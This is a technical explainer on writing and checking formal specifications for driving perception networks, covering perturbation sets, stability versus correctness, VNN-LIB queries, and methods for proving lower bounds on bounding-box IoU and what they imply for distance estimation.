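# Formal specifications for object detection, segmentation and lane estimation in driving

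## What must a checkable property of a perception network say?

Cars that drive themselves or brake automatically get information about their surroundings largely from neural networks that process camera images. An object detector draws rectangles, called bounding boxes, around cars and pedestrians. A segmentation network assigns every pixel a class such as road, pavement or person. A lane estimator computes where the lane runs and how far the car is from its centre. Engineers normally evaluate these networks by running them on thousands of annotated images and counting the errors. Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that the network meets a requirement on every input in some set, including images that no camera has recorded.

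Such a proof is only as useful as the requirement it proves. In ordinary software, the requirement usually exists before the code. For example, a sorting routine must return the items it received in ascending order, which translates directly into logic. No comparably precise requirement exists for "find the pedestrians", yet a verifier (the program that looks for the proof) accepts only conditions on numbers. Someone therefore has to write a *property*, or specification: a statement that, for every input in a given set, the network's output satisfies a given condition.

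### A pedestrian at 30 metres

In this example, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is mounted level, 1.5 m above a flat road, and produces images 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide stands 30 m ahead. An object's size in the image is the focal length times its real size, divided by its distance, so the pedestrian appears 1,000 × 1.7 / 30 ≈ 57 pixels tall and about 17 wide. The feet are 1.5 m below the camera, so by the same rule they appear 1,000 × 1.5 / 30 = 50 pixels below the horizon. The top of the head is about 7 pixels above it. The pedestrian's bounding box covers about 950 of the image's roughly two million pixels, or less than 0.05%.

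### The general form

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey from 2018, take the general form over from program verification:

∀x, y. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y)

Here x is the input and y the network's output on it. P picks out the inputs of interest, and Q is the condition their outputs must meet. For perception it pays to make one more ingredient visible, because most versions of Q compare the output with some reference answer r:

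for all x in S(x₀): Q(f(x), r)

where f is the network, x₀ a recorded image and S(x₀) the set of altered versions of it, the perturbation set. Somebody has to choose S, r and Q, and a proof inherits the weaknesses of all three.

The set S can have one dimension or millions. If a single number b shifts the brightness of every pixel together, S is a line segment in the space of images. If every colour value may vary independently within a limit, S is a box with 6.2 million dimensions for the camera above. Both sets are *local*, meaning that they surround one photograph, and both fall far short of "all pictures of a pedestrian at 30 m". A *global* property drops x₀ and covers every possible input, most of which look like static. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, complain that counterexamples to global properties often lie outside the data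 the network was built for and so teach its developers little. Seshia and colleagues prefer to define closeness between scenes (positions of cars, state of the road) and then render the scenes as images. They concede that much work remains on what such a scene space should contain and how rendering relates to the network's real operation.

The reference r is usually the ground truth that a human annotator marked on x₀, the network's own output on x₀ (the clean prediction), or the output of another network, such as the original from which engineers derived a smaller, faster copy.

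Q depends on the task and can be as simple as "the same class" or "within 0.2 m". For boxes it is often a bound on IoU, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

### Stable and wrong

The choice of the reference r is where a proof can go most badly wrong. Let S contain every version of the image x₀ with its brightness changed by up to 10 per cent, including x₀ itself, and suppose the detector misses the pedestrian at 30 m and outputs no box on any image in S. If r is the clean prediction, the property is *stability*, which requires that the output does not change across S. A verifier can prove that this holds, even though a car relying on the detector would drive straight at the pedestrian. If r is the ground truth, the property is *correctness*, which requires some box close to the annotated one on every image in S. This fails because the detector outputs no box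 on x₀.

Researchers use "robustness" for two different properties. Seshia and colleagues define local robustness as avoiding a set of forbidden outputs, such as every label except the correct one. Xie and colleagues define it as agreement with the network's own output on the original image. If a results table says only "robust", readers can't tell which property was proved.

Stability is still useful because it needs no annotation, so engineers can check it on any footage they have. It also bounds the error across S, but only if the error on the clean image is known. If a lane estimator is 0.1 m off on the clean image and its output moves by at most 0.2 m across S, it is never more than 0.3 m off.

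### What comes out of the network

Q is a condition on the network's output, and that output is rarely what the rest of the car uses.

A detector outputs a block of raw numbers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the annual contest for neural network verifiers, which included a cut-down version of the YOLOv2 detector. This detector takes an image of 52 by 52 pixels and returns a 125 × 13 × 13 tensor. The 13 × 13 part is a grid laid over the image, and each cell has five candidate boxes with 25 numbers each: four for position and size, one for confidence and twenty for the classes. The detector therefore returns 845 candidate boxes for every image, even one of an empty road.

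Two steps turn this tensor into a list of objects. The first, decoding, converts the raw numbers to pixel coordinates. In YOLOv2, the horizontal centre of a box is the cell's position plus a sigmoid of one raw number, and the width is a preset width times the exponential of another. Because a detector usually outputs several boxes for the same object, the second step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates. It discards boxes with low scores, keeps the highest-scoring box that remains, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats. If two pedestrians stand close together, NMS may wrongly delete the box around the farther one.

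So it matters whether a property refers to the tensor or to the final list. The contest's property refers to the tensor. It requires that, under any permitted change to the image, at least one box still predict the same object with enough confidence. NMS could remove that box afterwards. The network is simplified, according to the benchmark's description, and its input is only 52 by 52 pixels. Shrinking the whole 1,920 by 1,080 frame to that size would leave the pedestrian under three pixels tall and half a pixel wide.

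A segmentation network emits one score per class per pixel. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used set of annotated street scenes, that is over 39 million scores for the full frame. Each pixel then takes the class with the highest score, so "this pixel stays 'person'" means that its score for "person" exceeds the 18 others. This is a set of linear inequalities, which verifiers handle well. The difficulties are the number of inequalities and deciding which of the two million pixels have to be right.

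Lane estimators vary most in what they output. Some output points along each lane marking, some output the coefficients of a curve, and others output a single number for the car's sideways offset from the lane centre. Points and curves usually need fitting and projection onto the road before a steering controller can use them. A bound in pixels on a lane point is a different requirement from a bound in metres on the offset, and only the bound in metres uses the controller's units.

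### No formula for a pedestrian

Everything so far relies on someone's annotation of one image, because a general definition of "pedestrian" is hard to write. Xie and colleagues argue, using stop signs as the example, that a formula over pixels would have to capture every position, shape and orientation, and that anyone who had it could program the detector directly, without machine learning. Seshia and colleagues likewise consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception.

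Their way out is to specify the whole car. For an emergency braking system they write

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

where G means "at all times", AV is the vehicle and x_env the position of an obstacle. While the car moves, it must keep more than a distance Δ from anything in its environment. This is precise, and it is what people care about. Unfortunately it does not mention the detector. Seshia and colleagues had earlier derived constraints on the network's inputs from system-level formulas of this kind, and they describe the result as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, which is less than a specification of the network itself.

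Xie and colleagues take a different route and let a second network stand in for the missing definition. To state that a driving network f must slow down for stop signs, they train a *specification network* g that does nothing except recognise stop signs, and require:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Now the property is an ordinary constraint on the outputs of two networks, f and g. They suggest either training g explicitly, on different data from f and preferably with a different architecture, or taking it from a public repository or a regulator.

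The specification network g can also be wrong. If f and g both miss the same unusual pedestrian, the property holds for that image and the car does not brake. If g never answered "yes", the property would be true of every driving network. On German traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, the verifier proved for every network tested that whenever g recognised a given sign, f named it correctly. On handwritten digits, it found counterexamples to the same property in every case but one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues attribute the success on traffic signs to the low resolution. They may be right, but a g that rarely recognised signs could produce the same result, so g's detection rate should be reported alongside it.

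The other workaround is to specify how the output should respond when the object changes in a known way, without defining the object itself. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) did this in *veriFIRE* for an airborne wildfire detector, a joint project of the Hebrew University and the defence company Elbit Systems. They take infrared background images known to contain no fire and add a synthetic fire signal t, multiplied by an intensity α. Their first *consistency property* requires the detector's confidence at any α from 1 to 2 to be at least its confidence at α = 1. The verifier settled all 2,011 cases, proving the property in 1,134 and finding counterexamples in 877. In those 877 cases (44 per cent), the detector, which is already in operational use, became less confident at some brighter version of the fire.

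That failure rate is striking, but it is not the rate of missed fires, because the confidence can dip and still stay above the alarm threshold. The property is also weaker than true monotonicity, which requires the higher of any two intensities to give at least as much confidence as the lower. Refaeli and colleagues define the full property but check only against the fixed baseline, which requires one copy of the network instead of two.

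Their second property does involve the threshold. The score must stay high enough to raise the alarm whatever the fire's position within a pixel, the blur of the individual sensor and the intensity within the operating range. This is a correctness property, because they planted the fire themselves and so know the right answer without an annotator. It was far harder to check. Queries on a detector of only about 92,000 parameters produced 548 proofs and 212 counterexamples, while 1,251 hit the four-hour limit.

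It is unclear how far this carries over to driving. A distant fire is nearly a point of light that adds energy to a few pixels, and the sensor's manufacturer can supply a function for how the light spreads. A pedestrian hides the background instead of adding to it, and pedestrians vary in clothing, posture and whether they use a wheelchair. One could still paste a particular figure into a street scene and vary its contrast, but the proof would cover only that figure.

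### What a verdict is worth

A *sound* verifier never declares a false property proved. A *complete* verifier proves or disproves every property, given enough time. A *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *guarantee* is a statement, based on random samples and made with a stated confidence, that a property holds for at least a stated share of inputs.

To discourage unsound results, the contest organisers award 10 points for a correct verdict and subtract 150 for a wrong one. Completeness is usually conditional. For example, the developers of PyRAT, one of the entrants, claim it for networks built from ReLUs, functions that replace negative numbers with zero. The team behind another entrant, NNV, added a statistical method because it copes better with large networks, but they acknowledge that it gives only probabilistic guarantees. If about 4,600 random samples produce no failure, this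 supports the claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that the property holds for at least 99.9 per cent of inputs, but the remaining 0.1 per cent may include images that contain a pedestrian.

### Writing it down for a verifier

Most verifiers read two files: the network, in a format called ONNX, and the property, in a query language called VNN-LIB. Take a lane estimator that outputs one number, the car's offset in metres, on an image where the car is exactly centred. Its first layer adds a brightness change B to the recorded image. Leaving aside the version line, the query is:

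```
(declare-network lane
  (declare-input  B float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= B[0] -0.1) (<= B[0] 0.1)))
(assert (or  (< Y[0] -0.2) (> Y[0] 0.2)))
```

The last line describes the failure, an estimate more than 0.2 m off, because a query is a search for a counterexample. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no permitted brightness change produces such an error, so the property is proved.

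The example also shows that a correctness query and a stability query can differ only in two numbers. This query uses −0.2 and 0.2. If the network's clean prediction were 0.35 m, a stability query would use 0.15 and 0.55 instead. The file does not record where the two numbers came from.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the full grammar for queries. A query may combine conditions with "and" and "or", compare quantities, and add, subtract and multiply. It cannot use division, minimum, maximum, exponential or sine, and its only quantifier is the built-in question of whether a counterexample exists. Individual verifiers may accept less. Vehicle is a tool that generates queries from a more readable language, and its manual, *Verifying a specification*, says that verifiers often do not support even "or".

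Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input and one output. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced its successor in December 2025, and several of the additions suit perception. A network may now have several outputs, such as Roy and colleagues' example of one that returns a bounding box and class scores separately. A query may also refer to hidden layers, or to several networks at once. Xie and colleagues had to modify the verifier Marabou to accept a specification network alongside the network under test, a setup the new format can express directly. It can also declare two copies of the same network, which the full monotonicity property for wildfires requires. A given tool may still be unable to solve such a query, and the VNN-LIB project keeps a database of the features each verifier is reported to support. The older version is still around,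 and the tutorial that VNN-COMP scheduled for January 2026 covered both.

When the language lacks an operation, the usual remedy is to move the operation into the network. Suppose the requirement is that a particular YOLO box covers at least 10 of the 17 columns the pedestrian occupies, columns 960 to 977. The raw tensor holds neither the left edge l nor the right edge r of the box, and computing them takes a sigmoid and an exponential. So one appends layers that do the decoding, followed by layers that compute

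overlap = ReLU( [r − ReLU(r − 977)] − [960 + ReLU(l − 960)] )

The first bracket is the smaller of r and 977, and the second is the larger of l and 960. For a box from column 965 to column 985, the overlap is 977 − 965 = 12. The extended network outputs only the overlap, so the query becomes "is there an input with overlap < 10?"

Contest entries routinely build part of the specification into the network. One benchmark concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and its output must stay within a band that depends on the input. The version of VNN-LIB then in use did not allow output bounds that depend on the input, so the proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output and a linear layer that computes the band. Another benchmark, on power grids, needs sines and cosines to check the physics, and its proposers built the whole check into the network.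 Refaeli and colleagues instead add layers in front of the network that generate the image from a single intensity value or four blur parameters.

The verifier has to bound the added layers too, and exponentials or products are harder to bound tightly than ReLUs. The added layers can also contain mistakes or approximations. The blur layers in veriFIRE, for example, are a trained network that imitates the manufacturer's function. Refaeli and colleagues report that its error is below the sensor's noise, and they list verifying the network as future work. Finally, the file that passes verification differs from the one that runs in the vehicle. Roy and colleagues raise this objection to the older practice of merging several networks into one.

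They point to a further mismatch that affects even an unmodified network. Many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step, so a property proved by a very small margin may fail on the actual hardware. Version 2.0 still permits such proofs, but whoever writes the query must explicitly accept this risk by declaring the variables as `real`.

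## What does a proven lower bound on IoU establish?

Most attempts to prove something about a detector's boxes use IoU as the condition on the output. Call the edges of the predicted box l, r, b and t (left, right, bottom, top) and those of the annotated box L, R, B and T. The two boxes share a rectangle with

width = min(r, R) − max(l, L)
height = min(t, T) − max(b, B)

where a negative result counts as zero. If I is the area of this shared rectangle, P the area of the predicted box and G the area of the annotated one, then

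IoU = I / (P + G − I)

The formula subtracts I because P + G counts the overlap twice.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, built a property on this for detectors that locate a runway during landing. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and they published the method in 2025 under the name VerifIoU. The property is

for all x in S(x₀): IoU(top box of f(x), annotated box) ≥ τ

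where the top box is the candidate with the highest score and τ is a threshold, 0.5 in their tests. They call this "box stability". Since the reference is the ground truth, it is really a correctness property. It also assumes that the perturbation leaves the runway where it was in the image, which is reasonable for noise and brightness but not for a shaking camera.

### What a threshold of 0.5 permits

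A box that satisfies this property can still move a long way. Suppose the annotated box is 10 pixels wide, and the detector outputs only its left half on one image and only its right half on a slightly brighter one. Both predictions have an IoU of 0.5 with the annotated box, so the property holds, yet the two predictions don't overlap.

IoU also doesn't distinguish boxes that are too small from boxes that are too large. A predicted box that covers half of the true box and nothing else scores 0.5, and so does one that contains the true box and has twice its area. The component that uses the box may tolerate one of these errors but not the other. In a landing system, for example, a later stage estimates the aircraft's position from the corners of the runway and becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and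 Conformal mAP* (2025) therefore counts a detection as robust only if the predicted box reaches the IoU threshold and encloses the whole annotated box.

A fixed threshold is also much stricter for small objects. The pedestrian at 30 m is about 57 pixels tall and 17 wide. If each edge of the predicted box is off by up to one pixel, the IoU is still at least 0.85. At 60 m the same error can lower it to about 0.7, and at 120 m to below 0.5.

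*Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) describes an IoU threshold of 0.5 as a common assumption in object detection. Cohen and colleagues list the choice of threshold, and the distance from which the detector should meet it, as open questions, and neither team derives 0.5 from a hazard.

### Why verifiers struggle with IoU

The IoU formula contains a minimum, a maximum and a division, none of which the VNN-LIB query language supports, and it multiplies a width by a height, both of which depend on the image. Verifiers usually handle a curved function by enclosing it between straight lines. Cohen and colleagues point out that IoU is not convex, concave or piecewise linear, so straight lines fit it badly. IoU also rises as the right edge of a predicted box moves outwards to the true edge, then falls as it moves further.

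They split the work into two steps. An existing verifier first computes a range for each of the four edges that contains the edge's position for every image in S(x₀). Their own method then computes the lowest IoU that any box with edges in those ranges could have. If this is at least τ, the property is proved. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the ranges may include boxes that the detector never outputs.

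### One box, two lower bounds

The lower bound on IoU depends on how one does the arithmetic. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels, with its edges at 0 and 10 in both directions, and each predicted edge may be off by up to one pixel either way. The predicted left edge lies between −1 and 1, and the predicted right edge between 9 and 11.

The straightforward method replaces each number in the formula by an interval and applies the rules of interval arithmetic one operation at a time. For a difference, the smallest result is the smallest first term minus the largest second term. This gives:

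| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Shared width (and height) | 9 − 1 = 8 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Shared area I | 8 × 8 = 64 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Predicted area P | 8 × 8 = 64 | 12 × 12 = 144 |
| Union P + G − I | 64 + 100 − 100 = 64 | 144 + 100 − 64 = 180 |
| IoU | 64 / 180 ≈ 0.36 | 100 / 64 ≈ 1.56 |

An IoU of 1.56 is impossible, so something is wrong with the calculation. The union of 180 combines the area of the largest possible box with the overlap of the smallest, and no box has both. Part of the problem can be fixed because the union never shrinks when the predicted box grows. Its largest value is therefore 144, for the 12 by 12 box, which raises the lower bound on IoU to 64 / 144 ≈ 0.44, still below 0.5.

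Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by treating IoU as a single function of the four edges. Moving any one edge away from its true position lowers the IoU. If the edge moves outwards, the union grows and the overlap stays the same. If it moves inwards, the overlap loses a larger share of its area than the union does. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. In the example, the worst is the 8 by 8 box in the middle, with an IoU of 64 / 100 = 0.64. The other fifteen have values from 0.67 to 0.69. (If the ranges of the left and right edges overlap, the box could collapse to nothing and the bound is 0.)

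So the same detector on the same image passes an IoU threshold of 0.5 with exact bounds and fails it with step-by-step intervals. Both methods are sound, and the failure comes entirely from how the intervals are calculated.

### What this changed on runways

Cohen and colleagues tested both methods on two small networks, one locating handwritten digits placed on a black 90 by 90 background, the other locating runways in synthetic aerial images of 256 by 256 pixels from a dataset called LARD. Each network outputs four numbers, the edges of one box, with no score. It cannot leave out a box, and there is no competition for the top score. They report using 40 images from each dataset. On the runways, with the best of the three tools they tried for the first step (CROWN), they proved an IoU of at least 0.5 for the following shares of images:

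| Perturbation | Step-by-step intervals | Exact bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise, 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness, 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

(The percentages don't quite fit a sample of 40. For instance, 97.2 per cent matches 35 out of 36.) The exact method took longer than the simple one, but its time was negligible next to that of the first step, which pushes the perturbation through the network. The first step affects the result at least as much as the choice of IoU method does. When the first step used plain interval arithmetic, not a single box could be proved, whichever IoU method followed.

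The perturbations are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a brightness change of 0.008 is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The guarantees still became weak when the runway was far away. On one distant view, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34.

Cohen and colleagues also estimate how much noise a complete landing system can tolerate when a second network finds the runway's corners inside the predicted box. Their detector tolerated noise of 0.0002 on every test image, while another team had proved the corner network robust only up to 0.00000001. They use the smaller number for the whole system and call this combination naive. It is naive because the second network receives the part of the image inside the box, which changes whenever the box moves.

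### Removing the division

Elboher and colleagues, at the Hebrew University and Bar-Ilan University, get rid of the division with a line of algebra. The union is always positive, so

IoU > τ is equivalent to I − τ × (P + G − I) > 0

They append layers to the detector that compute the left-hand side, z, and use the verifier to check whether z can be zero or less. They say that this requires only subtraction and multiplication by known numbers, but that is true only of the last step. I and P are each a width times a height, and both factors vary with the image, so the verifier still has to bound products of unknowns.

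The rearrangement produces a query that an ordinary verifier accepts, but it does not tighten the bounds by itself. For the 10 by 10 box and τ = 0.5, step-by-step intervals give z ≥ 64 − 0.5 × 180 = −26, which proves nothing, although the true minimum is 64 − 0.5 × 100 = 14. Elboher and colleagues use the verifier Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which first searches for a counterexample, then tries a quick proof, and finally divides the problem into smaller cases.

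They trained networks of the kind Cohen and colleagues had used, with an added output for the class, on digits, runways and German traffic signs. The traffic sign images measure 64 by 64 pixels. For each dataset they took 100 images and 17 perturbation sizes. On digits and runways they also compared their method with the interval methods at τ = 0.5, allowing five minutes per query:

| | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
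|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, best interval method | 240 | 0 | 440 |
| Digits, division-free test | 183 | 240 | 257 |
| Runways, best interval method | 263 | 0 | 457 |
| Runways, division-free test | 135 | 259 | 286 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that their division-free test settles about 70 per cent more queries than the interval method. (For runways they give a total of 434, but the counts add up to 394, which would be 50 per cent more.) All of the gain comes from counterexamples. The interval method proved more queries on both datasets, nearly twice as many on runways, and took about a hundredth of a second per query, compared with 1.6 to 2.7 seconds for the division-free test. But a counterexample is an actual image on which the detector fails, and the interval method cannot supply one when its bound falls below the threshold.

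The runway network's mean IoU on unaltered test images is only 0.52, which is close to the threshold. Some of the 259 failures therefore probably involve boxes that were already poor before the image was altered.

For the traffic signs, the results depend heavily on τ. At a perturbation of 0.01, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7 increased the number of counterexamples from 4 to 28 and then 58. At 0.0001, a change far too small to see, the same increases in τ reduced the number of proofs from 100 out of 100 to 84 and then 55. The network's mean IoU on unperturbed images is 0.73, so a typical box can lose only about 0.03 before it falls below a threshold of 0.7.

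### Centres and widths instead of edges

Decoding the raw output of a detector such as YOLO gives a box's centre, width and height, which determine its edges. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to get better bounds.

Suppose a YOLO-style detector places the centre of the earlier 10 by 10 box within half a pixel of the truth in each direction, and outputs a width and height between 9 and 11. The left edge can then lie anywhere from 4.5 − 5.5 = −1 to 5.5 − 4.5 = 1. The other edges also vary by one pixel either way, as before, so the exact method for edges again gives 0.64. But that figure comes from a box 8 pixels wide, and this detector never outputs a box narrower than 9. The worst box it can produce is 9 by 9 and lies inside the true one, with an IoU of 81 / 100 = 0.81. The edge method gives a lower figure because converting to separate edge ranges discards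 the fact that the left and right edges depend on the same centre and width.

Brückner and colleagues keep that information. The detectors SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 decode the centre and width with monotonic formulas, so a range for the raw output converts exactly into a range for the centre or the width. Since l + r is twice the centre and r − l is the width, these ranges become four limits on the pair (l, r), which enclose a tilted rectangle when l is plotted against r.

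The lowest and highest IoU must occur at one of a few points of this region. Along any stretch of its border between two kinks in the function, IoU is constant, only rises or only falls, so only the ends need checking. The 13 candidates are the 4 corners, the 8 points where the border lines cross the true position of an edge, and the true pair (L, R). The vertical direction has another 13, giving 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. The program discards those that violate the limits or do not form a box, and computes the IoU of the rest.

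The scores are uncertain too. If one box may score between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could score higher. IoUCert keeps every box that could score highest, and declares the image robust only if all of them have enough overlap, a high enough score and the right class. This check does not cover NMS. Brückner and colleagues assume that the detector outputs only its highest-scoring box, and they leave scenes with several objects for future work. An image can therefore count as robust even if the real detector would output a false box beside the correct one.

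They trained SSD and a small version of YOLOv3 on LARD runways, and took a simplified YOLOv2 from the verification contest. SSD has 11.3 million parameters and YOLOv3 8.7 million. For each model they drew 50 images that it handled correctly before any perturbation. These are the numbers proved robust out of 50:

| Detector | Brightness 0.1 | Brightness 0.3 | Brightness 0.5 | Contrast 0.1 | Contrast 0.3 | Contrast 0.5 |
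|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 42 | 30 | 14 |
| YOLOv2 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 50 | 48 | 36 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 50 | 43 | 40 |

The verifier showed that the property fails for nearly all the remaining images. Only three queries timed out, all for SSD at a brightness change of 0.5. YOLOv3 also withstood motion blur well. At the strongest setting, 43 to 49 of the 50 images remained robust, depending on blur direction and image size.

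This is a big advance over networks that output four numbers. The brightness changes are also large enough to matter on a road, since a change of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. The choice of perturbation helped, because a brightness change has only one dimension, which a verifier can divide into short ranges.

Brückner and colleagues also changed the networks to make them easier to verify. Detectors normally shrink their internal images by keeping the largest value in each small patch, but the modified networks take the average. On the 64 by 64 YOLOv3 this hardly affected accuracy (86.6 per cent against 86.9 on a standard measure). At a brightness change of 0.3, the verifier completed the proof for all 50 images with averaging. With the usual design it did so for only 15 and timed out on 33. A manufacturer that wants such a guarantee may have to deploy the averaging version.

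The larger YOLOv3 is far more accurate than the smaller one, scoring 98.8 per cent on the same measure, yet fewer of its images stayed robust. This is partly because robustness was tested only on images that the detector got right, so a poor detector can score 50 out of 50 on the easy images it handles.

### Tighter bounds, similar running times

Tighter bounds on IoU usually made little difference to verification time when Brückner and colleagues compared their method with the edge-based method of Cohen and colleagues. They built both into the same program and tested them on SSD and YOLOv2. The new method's intervals for IoU were more than 50 per cent narrower, but the running times mostly differed by less than 5 per cent, and the older method was sometimes faster. On SSD with a brightness change of 0.05, for instance, the new method examined 1,192 cases on average instead of 1,236, but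 took 405 seconds instead of 390.

A complete verifier can make up for loose bounds by dividing the problem. Suppose the predicted box grows steadily with brightness, from 8 by 8 at the dark end of the range to 12 by 12 at the bright end, always centred on the true 10 by 10 box. Over the whole range, step-by-step interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.36, which is too low to prove that IoU stays above 0.5. The verifier can then split the range in half. In the bright half, the predicted box always covers the true one, and the same arithmetic gives 100 / 144 ≈ 0.69. The dark half gives only 0.47, but splitting it again gives 0.55 and 0.68. These three pieces together prove that IoU stays above 0.5 over the whole range.

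Tight bounds reduce the number of cases the problem must be divided into, but each bound takes longer to compute. In the SSD example they saved 44 cases out of 1,236, which would have reduced the running time only if each remaining case had taken less than about 3.7 per cent extra time. If a verifier makes a single pass and never divides the problem, as in the runway tests at Airbus, the result depends on how tight the bound is. If it does divide the problem, it usually reaches the same verdict in about the same time with either bounding method. IoUCert's main advance is therefore that it can handle real detector architectures at all.

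### Adding a clean error to a stability proof

All these methods check correctness directly. Deriving a guarantee against the ground truth from a stability proof instead requires knowing how the IoU between the ground truth and the clean prediction combines with the IoU between the clean and perturbed predictions.

The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance. It is never negative, it is zero only for identical boxes, and it is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third box is never shorter than the direct route. Here is a short proof. Throw darts at random at a wall on which the boxes are drawn, and for each box write down the number of the first dart that lands inside it. Boxes A and B get the same number exactly when the first dart to hit either of them hits both. The probability of this is their shared area divided by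 the area they cover together, which is their IoU. So 1 − IoU is the probability that their numbers differ. If the numbers of A and C differ, the number of B cannot equal both, so it differs from at least one of them. The probability that A and C differ is therefore at most the probability that A and B differ plus the probability that B and C differ. In terms of IoU:

IoU(A, C) ≥ IoU(A, B) + IoU(B, C) − 1

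If the clean prediction has an IoU of 0.8 with the truth, and a verifier proves that the perturbed box keeps an IoU of at least 0.8 with the clean one, the perturbed box is guaranteed an IoU of only 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 with the truth. Some boxes reach this bound. Suppose the true box runs from column 0 to column 8, the clean prediction from 0 to 10 and the perturbed prediction from 2 to 10, all with the same height. The clean prediction has an IoU of 8/10 with each of the other two boxes, but the perturbed box has an IoU of only 6/10 with the truth.

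The loss becomes severe for an inaccurate detector. The runway network that Elboher and colleagues trained has an average clean IoU of 0.52, and at that value a stability proof would need a threshold of 0.98 to guarantee an IoU of 0.5 with the ground truth. For an annotated image, it makes more sense to check correctness directly, because the sum allows for the worst combination of the two errors even if the detector never produces it.

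## Does a high IoU place the object safely?

The planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed, needs to know how far away a pedestrian is and how much of the road they occupy. IoU measures neither. With a single camera, the distance can come from the bottom edge of the box, because on a flat road a pedestrian's feet appear closer to the horizon the farther away they stand. For a level camera,

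distance = focal length × camera height / pixels from the horizon to the feet

The feet of the pedestrian at 30 m are 50 pixels below the horizon, which gives a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 m. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* (Stein, Mano and Shashua, 2003) describes a cruise control built on one camera and works out how the camera's geometry limits the accuracy of the distance. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (2020) describes a system that finds the horizon from the lane boundaries and the camera height from a known lane width, then projects a point in the image onto the road.

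### Five pixels off the bottom

Suppose the detector's box is correct except that its bottom edge is five pixels too high. The box still covers 51.7 of the pedestrian's 56.7 pixels of height, so its IoU is 0.91. But the feet seem to be 45 pixels below the horizon, so the estimated distance is 33 m instead of 30 m. If the five pixels are missing from the top instead, the IoU is again 0.91 but the estimate stays at 30 m. If the box extends five pixels too far down, the IoU is 0.92 and the estimate is 27 m, so the car brakes a little early.

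At a threshold of 0.5, the box can lose its lower half. Its bottom edge is then only 21.7 pixels below the horizon, so the planner places the pedestrian at 69 m. A box with the right top and bottom but twice the true width also has an IoU of 0.5, yet it contains the whole pedestrian and gives the correct distance. A proof that IoU stays at least 0.5 does not rule out either box.

The relative error does not depend on how far away the pedestrian is, because the box and the gap between horizon and feet shrink together. A threshold of τ lets the box lose a share 1 − τ of its height. For a person 1.7 m tall and a camera 1.5 m above the road, this can multiply the distance by up to

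1.5 / (1.5 − 1.7 × (1 − τ))

which is 2.3 at τ = 0.5 and 1.13 at τ = 0.9.

Tanaka, Aoki and colleagues counted such cases on real street images in *Specification Based Testing of Object Detection for Automated Driving Systems via BBSL* (2023). Under their simplest rule, the car must stop if a vehicle's box reaches into the bottom 100 rows of a 375-row image. They ran a YOLOv3 detector on 349 images from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a moving car. For each of 2,736 vehicles, they checked whether the predicted box led to the same decision as the annotated one. They counted each vehicle the detector missed as a wrong decision.

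| Correct decision | IoU passes 0.6, decision right | IoU passes 0.6, decision wrong | IoU fails 0.6, decision right | IoU fails 0.6, decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 404 | 28 | 34 | 103 |
| Do not stop | 1,744 | 4 | 345 | 74 |

Of the 432 vehicles that required a stop and passed the IoU test, 28 (6.5 per cent) had a box that would have let the car drive on. Another 379 vehicles failed the IoU test although the car would have done the right thing. These numbers should be interpreted with care. In Tanaka and colleagues' example of a missed stop, the vehicle is close to the stopping line, where a slight shift is enough to change the decision. One of the 345 "right" decisions concerns a distant vehicle that the detector never found. The decision was right because the detector had found a nearer vehicle that partly hid the distant one.

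### When the bottom edge does not set the distance

The arithmetic above does not apply to cars with a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, or a stereo camera, which computes it from the difference between two images. It also does not apply to networks that learn to estimate distance directly, such as the single-camera network described in NVIDIA's *To Go the Distance, We Built Systems That Could Better Perceive It*. NVIDIA trained that network on distances measured by radar and lidar so that it would not depend on a flat road. The box may still matter in all these systems because it can determine which lidar points or depth values the software assigns to the pedestrian, but five missing pixels no longer change the estimated distance by three metres.

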